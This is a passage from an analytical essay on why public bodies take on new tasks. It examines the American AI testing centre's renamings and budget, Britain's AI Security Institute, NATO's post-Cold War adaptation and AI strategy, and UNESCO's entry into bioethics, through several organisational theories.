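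The centre's next change of name almost certainly resulted from an executive order rather than from its own work. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the same evening. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's long-standing web page on AI, used the new wording by the following day. By 12 October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

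The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one that Lutnick issued in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's mandate did not change, and neither did its operational scope, as far as the mandate shows, although the new name might suggest that the centre had moved on to a more powerful kind of technology.

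### What Congress has offered

The centre's regular budget stayed at $10 million a year through all of this, from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's count is about $15 million because it includes a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress set up to help agencies improve their technology.

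Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored H.R. 9363, a bill that would write the centre into law. A later secretary could then not remake or close it by announcement. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. It would authorise spending of $20 million a year, double the present sum, but Congress would have to vote the money separately.

Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Transformer attributes the amendment's failure to House rules, which prevented the committee from exceeding $20 million.

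The $100 million figure also appears in the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. That draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Licensing auditors would be a real expansion of the centre's mission, and legislators proposed it. The bill that the committee approved provides only for a study of whether to move the centre and give it more powers.

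The centre's public supporters have come from outside it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte's committee in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", partly because private companies pay testing experts so much more. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. The staff's silence doesn't show that they are indifferent, because American agencies send their budget requests through the White House and civil servants are not free to campaign in Congress for more money.

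### The British institute and the international network

The British institute began as a taskforce on large AI models, for which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million in April 2023. In November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce had also been responsible for building up Britain's own AI capabilities and finding uses for AI in public services. Those jobs stayed with the technology department, so the institute started with a narrower scope.

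In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had taken office the previous summer, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. He added a team on the criminal misuse of AI, to be run jointly with the Home Office, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also said that its work would not change. These statements are hard to fully reconcile, but testing whether AI could help people with weapons and cyberattacks was already central to the institute's work and continued. Kyle made the announcement days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The government may have chosen its wording partly to stay close to Washington, but that would be the government's motive rather than the institute's.

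The new name did not restrict the staff's work very much. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Few people would call this "security" in the ordinary sense, but many of the researchers the institute had hired had long cared about it, and their conviction may well have played a part. However, the technology department announced the fund along with the institute, so ministers were content to support it, and the fund is no evidence that staff defied them.

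The British institute is now much better off than its American counterpart. Neither body has regulatory powers, but Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff and more influence across government, for example through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In documents published with some of their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The American centre may have found some that stayed confidential, so the comparison is a better guide to public standing than to technical skill.

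Transformer puts British funding at almost six times the American level, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The two probably count American funding differently. Eight times the $10 million that Congress appropriates is $80 million, and almost six times the $15 million that includes this year's share of the loan is a little under $90 million. Both ratios therefore imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, or eight to nine times regular American funding.

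The institutes' international network has also changed its name. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when the American government hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and was already using that name before March 2026. The name probably changed because the network's two most prominent members had both dropped the word "safety" from their own names in 2025. Institutes can also work together on measurement even when their governments disagree about the purpose of AI policy.

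### Who proposed the changes, and who gained

| Change | Who proposed or ordered it | What the institute got |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: taskforce becomes a permanent institute, 2023 | Prime minister | Permanence, but fewer tasks |
| Britain: "Safety" becomes "Security", 2025 | Technology secretary | A team on crime; less scope to study bias |
| US: "Safety" becomes "Standards and Innovation", 2025 | Commerce Secretary, for the president | It continued to exist, on the same budget |
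| US: director removed, April 2026 | White House | Nothing; it lost its leader |
| US: limits on publishing assessments, June 2026 | The administration | Nothing; it lost public visibility |
| US: "Super Intelligence" name, 2026 | The president, for all agencies | Nothing; the tasks stayed the same |
| US: place in law and $20 million a year, 2026 | Members of the House | Security and a doubled budget, if Congress passes the bill and votes the money |

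On the public record, ministers, presidents or legislators proposed all of these changes. Several left the American centre worse off, and a body in control of its own direction would not have chosen to lose a director or hide its results. The table is strong evidence about who can decide but weaker evidence about where ideas come from, because officials usually advise ministers in private and ministers announce the result as their own.

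This gap matters most for June 2025. The institute had lost the order behind much of its work, and the new administration distrusted the word "safety", so the institute faced the threat that the survival explanation requires. The published record names only Lutnick and Trump, but staff may have suggested to Lutnick that the centre could continue on the basis of standards, innovation and competition with China. If they did, the survival and government-control explanations would both apply, because staff would have been offering the government what they thought it wanted.

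### An agreement with the government's buyers

Initiative by the staff is most likely to show in smaller decisions that no president or minister announced. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions that in March 2026 the American centre formed a partnership with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Under a memorandum of understanding, the centre would help evaluate AI at the point of purchase for USAi, a GSA platform that gives agencies access to AI tools. This was a new role for the centre, which had mainly tested advanced models for national security risks.

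The agreement fits the survival explanation quite well. A small body with a flat budget and one main funder found a second part of government that could use its services. If agencies came to rely on its tests when they bought AI, they would have a reason to oppose closing it. In resource dependence theory's terms, the body was reducing its reliance on a single source of support.

But the agreement also fits what the government had already asked for. In his list of June 2025, Lutnick told the centre to work with other federal agencies to develop evaluation methods. He named the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others, but not the GSA, and he did not limit the centre to the agencies he named. Spreading the use of AI was also the first of the focus areas Kane presented that month. No one has reported that the GSA paid for the service, or which side approached the other.

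At most, the agreement shows that staff or their managers have some freedom in carrying out a broad instruction. Principal-agent theory allows for this, since a minister who wrote out every task in advance would gain little from delegating. The agreement would count against government control only if the centre had pursued it despite an objection, or in a direction that the administration did not favour. In the same period, the centre started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and another with the non-profit OpenMined on testing models while keeping data confidential. These projects do not settle the question either, because each could have come from officials looking for a role or from specialists who saw a technical problem.

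The Technology Modernization Fund loan is perhaps a better sign of initiative, because agencies have to apply to that fund. Somebody at the centre, or above it in NIST or the Commerce Department, sought money beyond what Congress had appropriated. The loan was large for such a small body, increasing its yearly funds by half. Even so, the money came from another part of the same government, on terms the government set, and has to be repaid. The loan shows that someone wanted the centre to have more resources, but not that they wanted to change its mission.

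### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. They would answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help run the centre about six months earlier. In November, Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, so this initiative too appears to have come from above the centre.

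Those who favour the move argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the move was made because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Events earlier in 2026 give the case for the move some support. The centre appears to have tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the administration restricted their export, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. Yet by Transformer's account, the outcome depended on a contest among people the president listens to, and the centre's evaluations had little effect. A body whose expertise doesn't reach decision-makers is of limited use and has trouble justifying a bigger budget.

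The White House can ask for more money for the centre, and Kratsios's support in July was helpful, but Congress has to appropriate it. The closer relationship had not yet brought the centre a larger regular budget, which was still $10 million a year in November.

Critics fear that officials who work for the president's advisers will soften or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a broader push to treat model safety as a national security issue, which calls for secrecy and leaves less room for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. But the American AI centre already had limited independence. Even when it reported only through the Commerce Department, the White House removed one director and the administration restricted publication. Under the new arrangement, such orders would reach the centre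 more directly.

A principal can also lose by controlling its agent too closely. A government report that an American model is safe will reassure foreign buyers only if they believe the testers could have published the opposite. The National Bureau of Standards faced this problem in 1953, after it tested a battery additive called AD-X2 and found that it did not work. The manufacturer complained, and Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks forced the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Scientists protested so strongly that Weeks kept him on. Weeks had the formal power to dismiss Astin, but using it would have destroyed public trust in the Bureau's findings.

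The AI centre has less of that protection. It is young, and much of what it finds about American models is not public. It may also face competition, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting private evaluation firms as a check on their companies. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, has asked what role that leaves for government testing. One argument for government testing is that developers can limit what private evaluators see and can stop using them. But developers can currently do much the same to the centre, because its agreements with them are voluntary.

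## The case that existing abilities find new uses, and NATO after the Cold War

The portable-assets explanation is that governments often give a new job to an existing body because extending it is cheaper than founding a new one. Scholars have developed this idea most fully for the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949 to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, NATO fought in the Balkans, kept the peace there, trained with its former enemies' armies and, more recently, wrote rules for military AI.

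### An alliance without an enemy

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power among states, see an alliance as states pooling their strength against a common enemy. They expect the alliance to break up once the enemy is gone, because its members no longer have a reason to contribute. Stephen Walt wrote in June 1990 that only a renewed Soviet threat was likely to preserve NATO in anything like its existing form. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known realist of the time, called NATO "a disappearing thing" that autumn.

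The German political scientist Gunther Hellmann (2006), in *A Brief Look at the Recent History of NATO's Future*, traced what became of these predictions. They left some room for interpretation, because neither man had specified how much NATO would have to change before it counted as gone, and Waltz had added that its name might linger. In 1997 Walt granted that an alliance can outlast its original conditions if one member is far stronger than the others, if the members share values or an identity, or if it is highly institutionalised. He still expected NATO to end eventually. Hellmann complained that scholars of every school adjusted their theories to fit awkward facts and then claimed to have explained them.

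In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz admitted that he had expected NATO to disappear, but argued that in a basic sense it had, because nobody could now name the country it protected its members against. In early July 1990 NATO had promised force plans for the new situation, and by the end of the month its main European members had announced large cuts without waiting for them. He thought NATO had become a means for the United States to keep its grip on European foreign and military policy. He cited a 1991 letter in which Reginald Bartholomew, an American under secretary of state, warned European governments against taking independent positions on defence. Waltz concluded that his prediction had failed because he had underestimated "America's folly".

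Waltz's argument is a version of the case that governments decide, in which one government makes most of the decisions. He has good evidence that Washington wanted NATO to continue, but he says less about why NATO was so convenient for Washington, or why the Europeans stayed when they could have left.

In *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, the American political scientist Robert McCalla (1996) had already tried to answer the second of these questions. He accepted that organisations have strong survival instincts, but pointed out that NATO survives only as long as its members want it to. So he turned to institutionalism, the school that studies how lasting rules and organisations help states cooperate. He saw NATO as one part of a broad relationship in which its members dealt with each other on many issues and at many levels. A government deciding whether to leave would have had to consider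 that whole relationship as well as the Soviet threat.

McCalla's concession limits how much the survival motive can explain in this case. NATO's headquarters had 2,640 officials in 1993, and Waltz presumed that most of them wanted to keep their jobs. That could explain why officials proposed new work, but not why more than a dozen governments agreed to it. The March of Dimes, which Waltz also mentions, differed because none of its many small donors could close it.

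### Wallander's theory of portable assets

McCalla's argument helps explain why members kept NATO, but not why NATO could do the new jobs they gave it. Celeste Wallander, then an academic and later an assistant secretary of defence in the Biden administration, addressed that question in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (2000).

Wallander starts from the premise that creating an institution is much harder than maintaining one, because states have to agree on new rules and procedures. States that abandon an institution may also fail to agree on a replacement. Earlier institutionalists had largely relied on this argument alone. Wallander objected that, by the same reasoning, the Warsaw Pact, the alliance of the Soviet Union and its East European satellites, should have survived. The argument is also hard to test, because anyone can conclude afterwards that an institution survived because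 it was worth keeping.

She then borrowed economists' distinction between specific and general assets. A specific asset does one job very well but loses most of its value when the job changes, while a general asset is useful for many jobs but usually less good at any one of them. For example, American naval bases in the western Pacific will remain worth their cost after the Cold War only if they help with a new problem in the same place, such as China, whereas aircraft carriers can sail somewhere else.

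In effect, states weigh the difficulty of adapting an old institution against that of building a new one. The earlier argument established only that building is difficult. Wallander's distinction explains why some institutions are easier to adapt than others.

Finally, she separates two kinds of security problem. One is a deliberate threat from a state that is able and willing to attack, which other states answer by threatening it in return. The other is instability and mistrust, which do damage without any such enemy, as when neighbours misread each other's intentions or a civil war sends refugees across a border. States deal with these problems through openness, mediation and limits on what each does alone. She therefore expects an alliance equipped only for a deliberate threat to end when the threat does, and one with general assets, or specific assets suited to instability and mistrust,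 to adapt.

NATO had both, partly because of Germany. In the 1950s its members needed West German troops but feared a rearmed Germany. They let West Germany join in 1955 on condition that it had no general staff, which in practice put its forces under NATO's supreme commander. This structure stopped members from planning their defence alone, which had nothing to do with deterring Moscow, and it was still useful when Moscow was no longer the enemy.

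| What NATO had by 1989 | Wallander's class | What became of it in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| The North Atlantic Council, where members decide by consensus, and its civilian staff | General | Members used it to decide on action in the Balkans |
| A joint military command with its own headquarters, known as SHAPE | General | It planned and ran the Balkan missions |
| Common procedures and equipment that fit together | General | NATO shared them with non-members |
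| Short-range nuclear weapons and plans to escalate to their use | Specific to the Soviet threat | NATO cut the deployed weapons by 80 percent |
| Large forces near the German border, ready within days | Specific to the Soviet threat | American troops in Europe fell from 325,000 to 100,000 |
| Multinational forces, joint defence policy and civilian control of armies | Specific to mistrust among members | They became a model for new members and partners |

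Wallander said in advance that her theory would be wrong if NATO had lasted by putting its anti-Soviet forces to new uses, or if its general assets had proved useless in the Balkans. Members shed most of what they had built against the Soviet Union and kept most of the rest.

### New roles, and the return of the old one

At its London summit in 1990, NATO declared that it no longer regarded the Soviet Union as an adversary. In November 1991 its members agreed a new Strategic Concept, the document that sets out the alliance's purpose. The core was still collective defence, the promise in Article 5 of the treaty to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. But the document named ethnic rivalries, territorial disputes and economic upheaval in eastern Europe as the more likely dangers.

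The war in Yugoslavia tested this almost at once, and NATO was unprepared because its forces had planned and trained only for collective defence. In 1993 they began to enforce a United Nations flight ban and an arms embargo, and planned to protect UN peacekeepers, many of whom came from NATO countries. NATO carried out air strikes in 1994 and 1995. After the Dayton peace agreement of November 1995, it sent a peacekeeping force to Bosnia under the headquarters of its existing rapid reaction corps. Planners later gave each national contingent its own sector, as they had done in West Germany during the Cold War.

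NATO's existing abilities were not enough in Bosnia. The alliance lacked light, mobile troops trained in peacekeeping, so its members had to create them. To command such troops, NATO developed the combined joint task force, a mobile headquarters that it could assemble for a single mission.

Partnership for Peace, a programme of joint planning and exercises with non-members, began in 1994. Its designers had wanted to call it "Partnership for Peacekeeping" but shortened the name after eighteen American soldiers died in Somalia. The programme forced NATO to share technical standards that it had kept secret from these countries for forty years, because a joint exercise fails if one army's fuel hoses don't fit another's tanks. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic went further and joined the alliance in 1999. To prepare them, the American research organisation RAND calculated the average readiness,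 technology and staffing of members' forces, so that each applicant could see what it had to change.

The air war over Kosovo in the same year fits the theory less well. A senior American defence official conceded to Wallander that the US Air Force had supplied 85 percent of it. NATO contributed a command structure and a collective decision, both of which mattered politically, but most of the military capability belonged to the United States.

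Afghanistan is a fairer test because it came after Wallander had published. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the allies invoked Article 5 for the first time. The United States then fought mostly with its own forces and with help it arranged country by country, as Hellmann describes. NATO's general assets were available, but the United States, the member that most needed help, preferred to do without them. NATO took command of the international force in Afghanistan in 2003 and stayed until the defeat of 2021. In 2022 NATO published an article in its own magazine that endorsed Wallander's account of portable assets but conceded that taking on a new task "is no guarantee of achieving the right result". The theory predicts whether an alliance will be able to take on a job, but not how well it will do it.

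NATO adopted its first cyber defence policy in 2008, after attacks on Estonian networks the year before, and in 2016 it recognised cyberspace as a domain of military operations. Members did not have to rewrite the treaty for any of these roles. If a mandate is defined narrowly as the treaty itself, NATO's mandate stayed the same while the scope of its operations changed greatly.

NATO's old task returned when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the alliance adopted a plan to make its forces readier. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO reinforced its eastern members. In 2025 the allies pledged to spend 5 percent of their national income on defence and related needs. Walt's condition of 1990, a renewed threat from Moscow, had been met, and it explains much of NATO's recent activity. But it can't explain how the alliance survived the 23 years between the Soviet collapse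 and Crimea. Wallander's theory explains those years better, and it also fits what came next. NATO could use its command structure and common procedures for the old task again, but members had to rebuild the large, ready forces they had cut.

### Alliances that ended

A theory of why institutions survive also has to explain why some fail. Wallander acknowledged that one surviving alliance was not enough to settle whether her theory was right. She called NATO a preliminary test and proposed comparing it with other institutions.

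The South East Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) and the Central Treaty Organization (CENTO), a similar pact in the Middle East, both ended in the late 1970s. The Soviet Union was still a threat then, so the loss of a common enemy can't fully explain why they ended. Neither pact had an integrated command like NATO's, which fits Wallander's theory. But their members had also drifted apart, SEATO's after the communist victory in Vietnam and CENTO's after the revolution in Iran, and they might well have abandoned a stronger organisation too. An asset can evidently find a new use without saving the organisation that built it. SEATO set up an engineering school in Bangkok that became independent in 1967 and still exists as the Asian Institute of Technology.

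The Warsaw Pact is harder for Wallander's argument to explain. It had a joint command, and its armies used far more uniform equipment than NATO's because most of it was Soviet. These look like general assets by her criteria, yet the Pact dissolved in 1991. Her best reply is that the Pact had no means of dealing with mistrust among its members. Its troops had invaded one of them, Czechoslovakia, in 1968. A simpler answer is that the new governments of eastern Europe wanted to leave, and assets that are easy to adapt don't help an alliance whose members no longer want to cooperate.

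The Western European Union, founded in 1954, had a mutual defence promise at least as strong as NATO's, but closed in 2011 after the European Union absorbed its work. One of the officials Wallander interviewed said that NATO would have been the same sort of body if it had consisted only of Article 5. Waltz attributes the Western European Union's weakness to American opposition, since the George H. W. Bush administration quickly ended French and German hopes of reviving it. The founding treaty suggests that its members also chose to leave it without assets, since the treaty required it to rely on NATO's military staff to avoid duplication.

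This last case exposes a weakness in the theory. Assets that look like an independent cause are themselves the result of what governments were willing to pay for a few decades earlier. Wallander partly accepts this, since she never denies that American power mattered. But she argues that power alone can't explain the pattern, because the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a forum that includes Russia, both expanded in the 1990s without much American help.

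Some of the classification also came after the fact. Wallander relied on interviews in 1999 with one analyst and fifteen American officials who had worked on NATO's changes. By her account, the fighting in Bosnia led members to see that NATO's core structures were general. If the mission had failed, a critic could have said that the same structures had been specific to the Cold War all along. This objection is weaker for assets that are clearly general, such as a procedure for reaching consensus, or clearly specific, such as a plan for nuclear escalation against the Soviet army. For assets in between, such as the command structure, a fair test would require someone to classify them before the new task arrives.

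A rival explanation has the same problem. The Atlantic Council's *NATO a Permanent Alliance* summarises a book by the political scientist Wallace Thies, who thinks NATO lasted because its founders designed it for more than one threat and because its members were liberal democracies with shared values. This distinguishes NATO from the Warsaw Pact, but not from the Western European Union, whose members were also democracies.

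The theory is therefore more convincing about which body gets a job once governments want it done than about whether they will want it done. Wallander's own evidence supports this reading. The officials she interviewed agreed that until about 1993, before it adapted, NATO had persisted through inertia, American leadership and a general feeling that it must not be allowed to disappear.

### What the staff wanted and what governments wanted

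Many people within NATO resisted new missions in the early 1990s, whereas the survival explanation would predict that they would push for them as soon as the Soviet threat faded. Wallander found deep reluctance in political and military circles to give up collective defence for what officials called "non-Article 5" missions. The American military at first doubted the value of Partnership for Peace, and SHAPE did not want to share its procedures. Their enthusiasm grew only after the exercises had gone well. Most officials were surprised by how popular the programme became with partner countries, which had come to watch the exercises and soon asked to help plan them.

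The officers' caution doesn't rule out a survival motive, since Anthony Downs's "conservers" also resist change until not changing looks more dangerous. But most of the reluctant officers were serving in national armies and would have had careers without NATO, and others seem to have initiated both the Balkan missions and enlargement.

Governments, however, had clear preferences even as the Cold War was ending. According to the 2022 article in NATO's magazine, President François Mitterrand of France and Hans-Dietrich Genscher, West Germany's foreign minister, wanted to merge the alliance into a security body for all of Europe. Chancellor Helmut Kohl preferred to keep NATO, as did Britain, Canada, Turkey and most of the European allies, and the Bush administration wanted NATO to include a united Germany and anchor the new order. Enlargement also had domestic causes. Waltz notes that President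 Clinton promoted it in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, cities with many voters of East European descent, and that American arms makers lobbied for it.

The staff did influence how decisions were made. Under NATO's "silence procedure", the secretary-general's office sends members a proposal that takes effect unless one of them objects. Governments dislike being the one to object, so whoever writes the proposal has an advantage. Seth Johnston, a US Army officer and historian of NATO, goes further and argues that the alliance's own bureaucracy played a pivotal and overlooked role throughout its adaptation. The silence procedure makes this plausible for details and timing. It is harder to believe for the decisions to bomb Bosnian Serb positions or to admit Poland, because governments had strong views of their own on both.

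### NATO's work on AI

NATO took up AI when its own purpose was again in doubt. In November 2019 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that the alliance was experiencing "brain death". A month later, according to the chronology in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, its leaders agreed a work plan for seven emerging technologies, including AI, and asked Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg to lead a review of NATO's future. Stoltenberg made innovation one of his priorities in June 2020 and appointed twelve outside experts the next month. They recommended a network of innovation centres and new ways of financing private firms. In June 2021 the leaders agreed to launch a start-up accelerator, known as DIANA, and an investment fund, which later reached €1 billion.

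A survival motive is credible here because doubts about NATO's relevance came before the new work. But the published order of events suggests that governments initiated the work on AI, since leaders endorsed it before Stoltenberg presented his priorities. This evidence is not conclusive, because NATO's staff usually prepare what leaders agree at summits. Stoltenberg's influence is easier to see in the accelerator and the fund, which took shape under his review.

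Defence ministers endorsed NATO's first AI strategy in October 2021, two months after the withdrawal from Afghanistan. It committed the allies to six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. In July 2024, NATO (2024) announced a revised strategy that also covered recent advances such as generative AI, which produces text and images. The revision prioritised making members' AI systems work together, as NATO has done for decades with equipment such as fuel hoses. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that NATO had released only a summary with few details.

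By 2024, Russia's war in Ukraine had given NATO a purpose, and its leaders restated their commitment to defend one another at the summit where they endorsed the revised strategy. If officials had taken up AI mainly to keep NATO relevant, their interest might have faded once its relevance was secure, but the work on AI grew. That growth fits better with the explanation that governments wanted AI for their armed forces, and the war gave them good reason to want it.

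NATO's plan to set a standard for responsible AI has gone much more slowly. In October 2022 ministers approved a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one expert nominated by each member country, to turn the six principles into practical guidance. Its main task was to develop a certification standard. The board's published founding document describes this as a process standard, meaning it would cover how people develop and check an AI system rather than set a score the system must reach. NATO's own bodies would have to comply once the board issued it, but member governments could choose whether to use it. The document also warns the board against raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI.

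The board first met on 7 February 2023 and began work on the standard, which NATO (2023) expected it to finish by the end of that year. In slides from May 2024, NATO (2024) still listed standards as part of the board's work, alongside assessments, toolkits and best practices. NATO's chronology, updated on 30 November 2026, almost three years after the deadline, includes the start of work on the standard but no completion. The board may have issued something internally or put its effort into the toolkits, but NATO had not publicly announced a finished standard that companies could use.

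Adoption has moved faster. In 2025 the allies agreed to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months. In June 2026 NATO's communications agency confirmed that the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled system for the alliance's military command, had reached full technical operation (NATO, 2026). At their Ankara summit the next month, the allies announced more than $40 billion over five years for defence against drones.

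The difference is roughly what the portable-assets theory would predict. NATO has long run a joint command and made equipment compatible, and Maven and the work on interoperability draw directly on that experience. Certifying that AI is lawful and unbiased takes other skills, which is presumably why the board's members could include philosophers and social scientists. But governments' priorities explain the difference just as well. Governments wanted working systems quickly because there was a war on the alliance's border, and they had made the standard optional for themselves from the beginning. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether members pressed for the standard and the board was unable to deliver it, or members stopped asking for it.

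## The case that expertise and conviction drive expansion, and UNESCO's move from bioethics to AI

The portable-assets theory helps explain which organisation gets a new job once somebody wants it done. Sometimes the people who want it done already work for the organisation. Their training may have convinced them that a problem matters, or they may keep running into it in their existing work. Either can happen even when the organisation's funding is secure and its member governments have asked for nothing new.

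### How one task leads to another

The American political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore made the best-known version of this argument. Earlier sociologists, beginning with Robert Michels's 1911 study of the German Social Democrats, had mostly described organisations that came to put their own survival ahead of their founders' purpose. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore accepted that officials care about money and turf but saw no reason to presume that these concerns dominate. They noted that many officials of NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had opposed their organisations' recent expansion, which Niskanen's budget model does not easily explain.

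Their argument starts from the German sociologist Max Weber, who thought that bureaucracies have authority because they follow impersonal rules and control specialised knowledge. Officials use that knowledge to decide what kind of problem they face. Staff at the UN refugee agency, for instance, help define who counts as a refugee, and World Bank economists help define what counts as development. Each definition implies work that somebody ought to do.

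In Barnett and Finnemore's example, the United Nations and the European Union trained police forces in non-Western countries because they believed Western methods of policing would support democracy. But a professional police force needs courts and prisons to deal with the people it arrests. The courts need trained lawyers, and the lawyers need a code of law. A training course can grow into a reform of the whole legal system because each step makes sense to the people taking it, even if none of them fears for their job.

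Redefining an old task can have the same effect. When "security" meant protection from foreign armies, UN officials had few grounds for getting involved in a country's internal affairs. During the struggle against apartheid in South Africa, the Security Council came to treat human rights abuses as a threat to security, and officials later used that link to justify work in many other countries.

Formal mandates seldom prevent this kind of growth, because most are vague. Barnett and Finnemore argue in *Rules for the World* (2004) that staff cannot simply carry out their mandates, because someone has to turn a broad mission statement into procedures. Governments often leave this work to the staff on purpose. Barnett and Finnemore also argue that officials take their missions seriously and develop their own ideas of good policy, which they sometimes defend against the governments that pay them.

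Expansion driven by conviction is not necessarily wise, and an organisation can do harm without anyone in it being selfish. Training gives experts a shared outlook, which can stop them from noticing what lies outside it. The same book blames the UN Secretariat's failure to recommend intervention in the first weeks of the Rwandan genocide on a peacekeeping culture that valued impartiality too highly.

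### What conviction predicts

Barnett and Finnemore explain why certain behaviour is possible or likely, and say they are not offering a law of the form "if X happens, then Y must follow". This makes their view hard to refute, but it still leads one to expect different things than an explanation based on self-interest would.

Officials who act from expertise can be expected to follow the connections their profession recognises, even into a field with little money, and to ignore well-funded fields that seem irrelevant to them. They should also carry out the new work, unlike the economic organisations in Gray's account, which often added work without carrying it out. Because they care about the problem, they should be fairly willing to let a better-placed organisation take the lead, whereas officials worried about relevance would want their own organisation to keep it. This last test does not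 fully separate the two motives, because an official who cares about the problem may sincerely believe that the rival would do the job badly.

A realist would object that officials mostly spread the ideas of powerful states, so the officials' own convictions make little difference. Barnett and Finnemore reply that this may be true in some cases but needs testing against evidence, and that a theory that treats organisations as tools of states gives nobody a reason to test it. A fair test needs a field that powerful states had not already taken up, and bioethics in the early 1990s came close to being one.

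### How UNESCO entered bioethics

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, such as who may use a person's genetic data. Annabelle Littoz-Monnet, a political scientist in Geneva, told an interviewer for the Graduate Institute's *International Bureaucracy in Bioethics* (2020) that no UN agency had a mandate in the field. The WHO's health mandate came closest, but UNESCO moved into the field first, even though it lacked the expertise.

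Federico Mayor, a Spanish biochemist who became UNESCO's Director-General in 1987, started UNESCO's move into bioethics. Littoz-Monnet's *International bureaucracies’ competence creep into bioethics* reports that attempts in the United States to patent parts of the human genome alarmed him, because he feared the genome would become an object of commerce. He wanted an international text on the subject and began giving UNESCO the means to write one. In 1992 UNESCO created a programme on the ethics of science and technology, run by a new bioethics unit. A year later Mayor's staff had an International Bioethics Committee of 36 outside experts, whose task was to work out how to draft the text.

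The officials also had to justify UNESCO's involvement in bioethics. Under its constitution, the organisation should promote respect for human rights through education, science and culture, so they presented bioethics as a human rights question. In 1997, UNESCO's member states adopted the resulting Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights. It was the first worldwide text of its kind, although it is not binding. UNESCO had widened the scope of its work without changing its constitution.

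The committee gave UNESCO expertise that its staff lacked. It included three Nobel laureates in medicine and one in chemistry. Most members were biologists, neurologists or doctors, fewer were lawyers, and very few specialized in ethics. A UNESCO official told Littoz-Monnet that the group's intellectual authority made it possible to draft a general text even though member states had shown little interest in one. Michèle Jean, who chaired the committee from 2002 to 2005, said that leaving a later draft to experts had produced "an independent, depoliticized reading of the issue".

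The committee's independence is open to question. Governments nominate candidates, but the Director-General selects the members, usually with the bioethics staff, and prepares the agenda in consultation with the committee's officers. Littoz-Monnet therefore treats the committee as part of UNESCO's bureaucracy. Governments got their own committee only in 1998, after they adopted the first declaration.

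Two more declarations followed, on human genetic data in 2003 and on bioethics and human rights in 2005. Koïchiro Matsuura, the Japanese diplomat who succeeded Mayor, made the ethics of science and technology one of UNESCO's five priorities. In 2005 UNESCO staff began helping governments set up national bioethics committees, and 14 countries had created one as a result by the time of Littoz-Monnet's study. UNESCO officials saw these committees as the best way to put the declarations into practice. The committees also gave UNESCO a group of people in each country with reason to value its work, whom Littoz-Monnet compares to a clientele.

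The WHO opened its own ethics department in 2002 and often competed with UNESCO for control of the field. It limited itself to writing guidelines on particular matters, such as organ transplants, and relied on university centres for much of the expertise. To qualify as a centre, a university department needed at least two years of joint work with the WHO and a plan that matched the WHO's priorities. The food agency, FAO, also set up an ethics panel. Within about ten years, bodies with different histories had all found that they needed ethicists. This suggests that developments in genetics, or imitation, mattered as well as Mayor's personal interest.

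Littoz-Monnet told the Graduate Institute that officials typically expand their organisation's work without announcing it. They act as if the new work followed naturally from what they already do, describe it as technical, and bring in respected experts to support it. This account challenges the portable-assets explanation because it implies that an organisation can enter a field first and acquire the assets as it goes.

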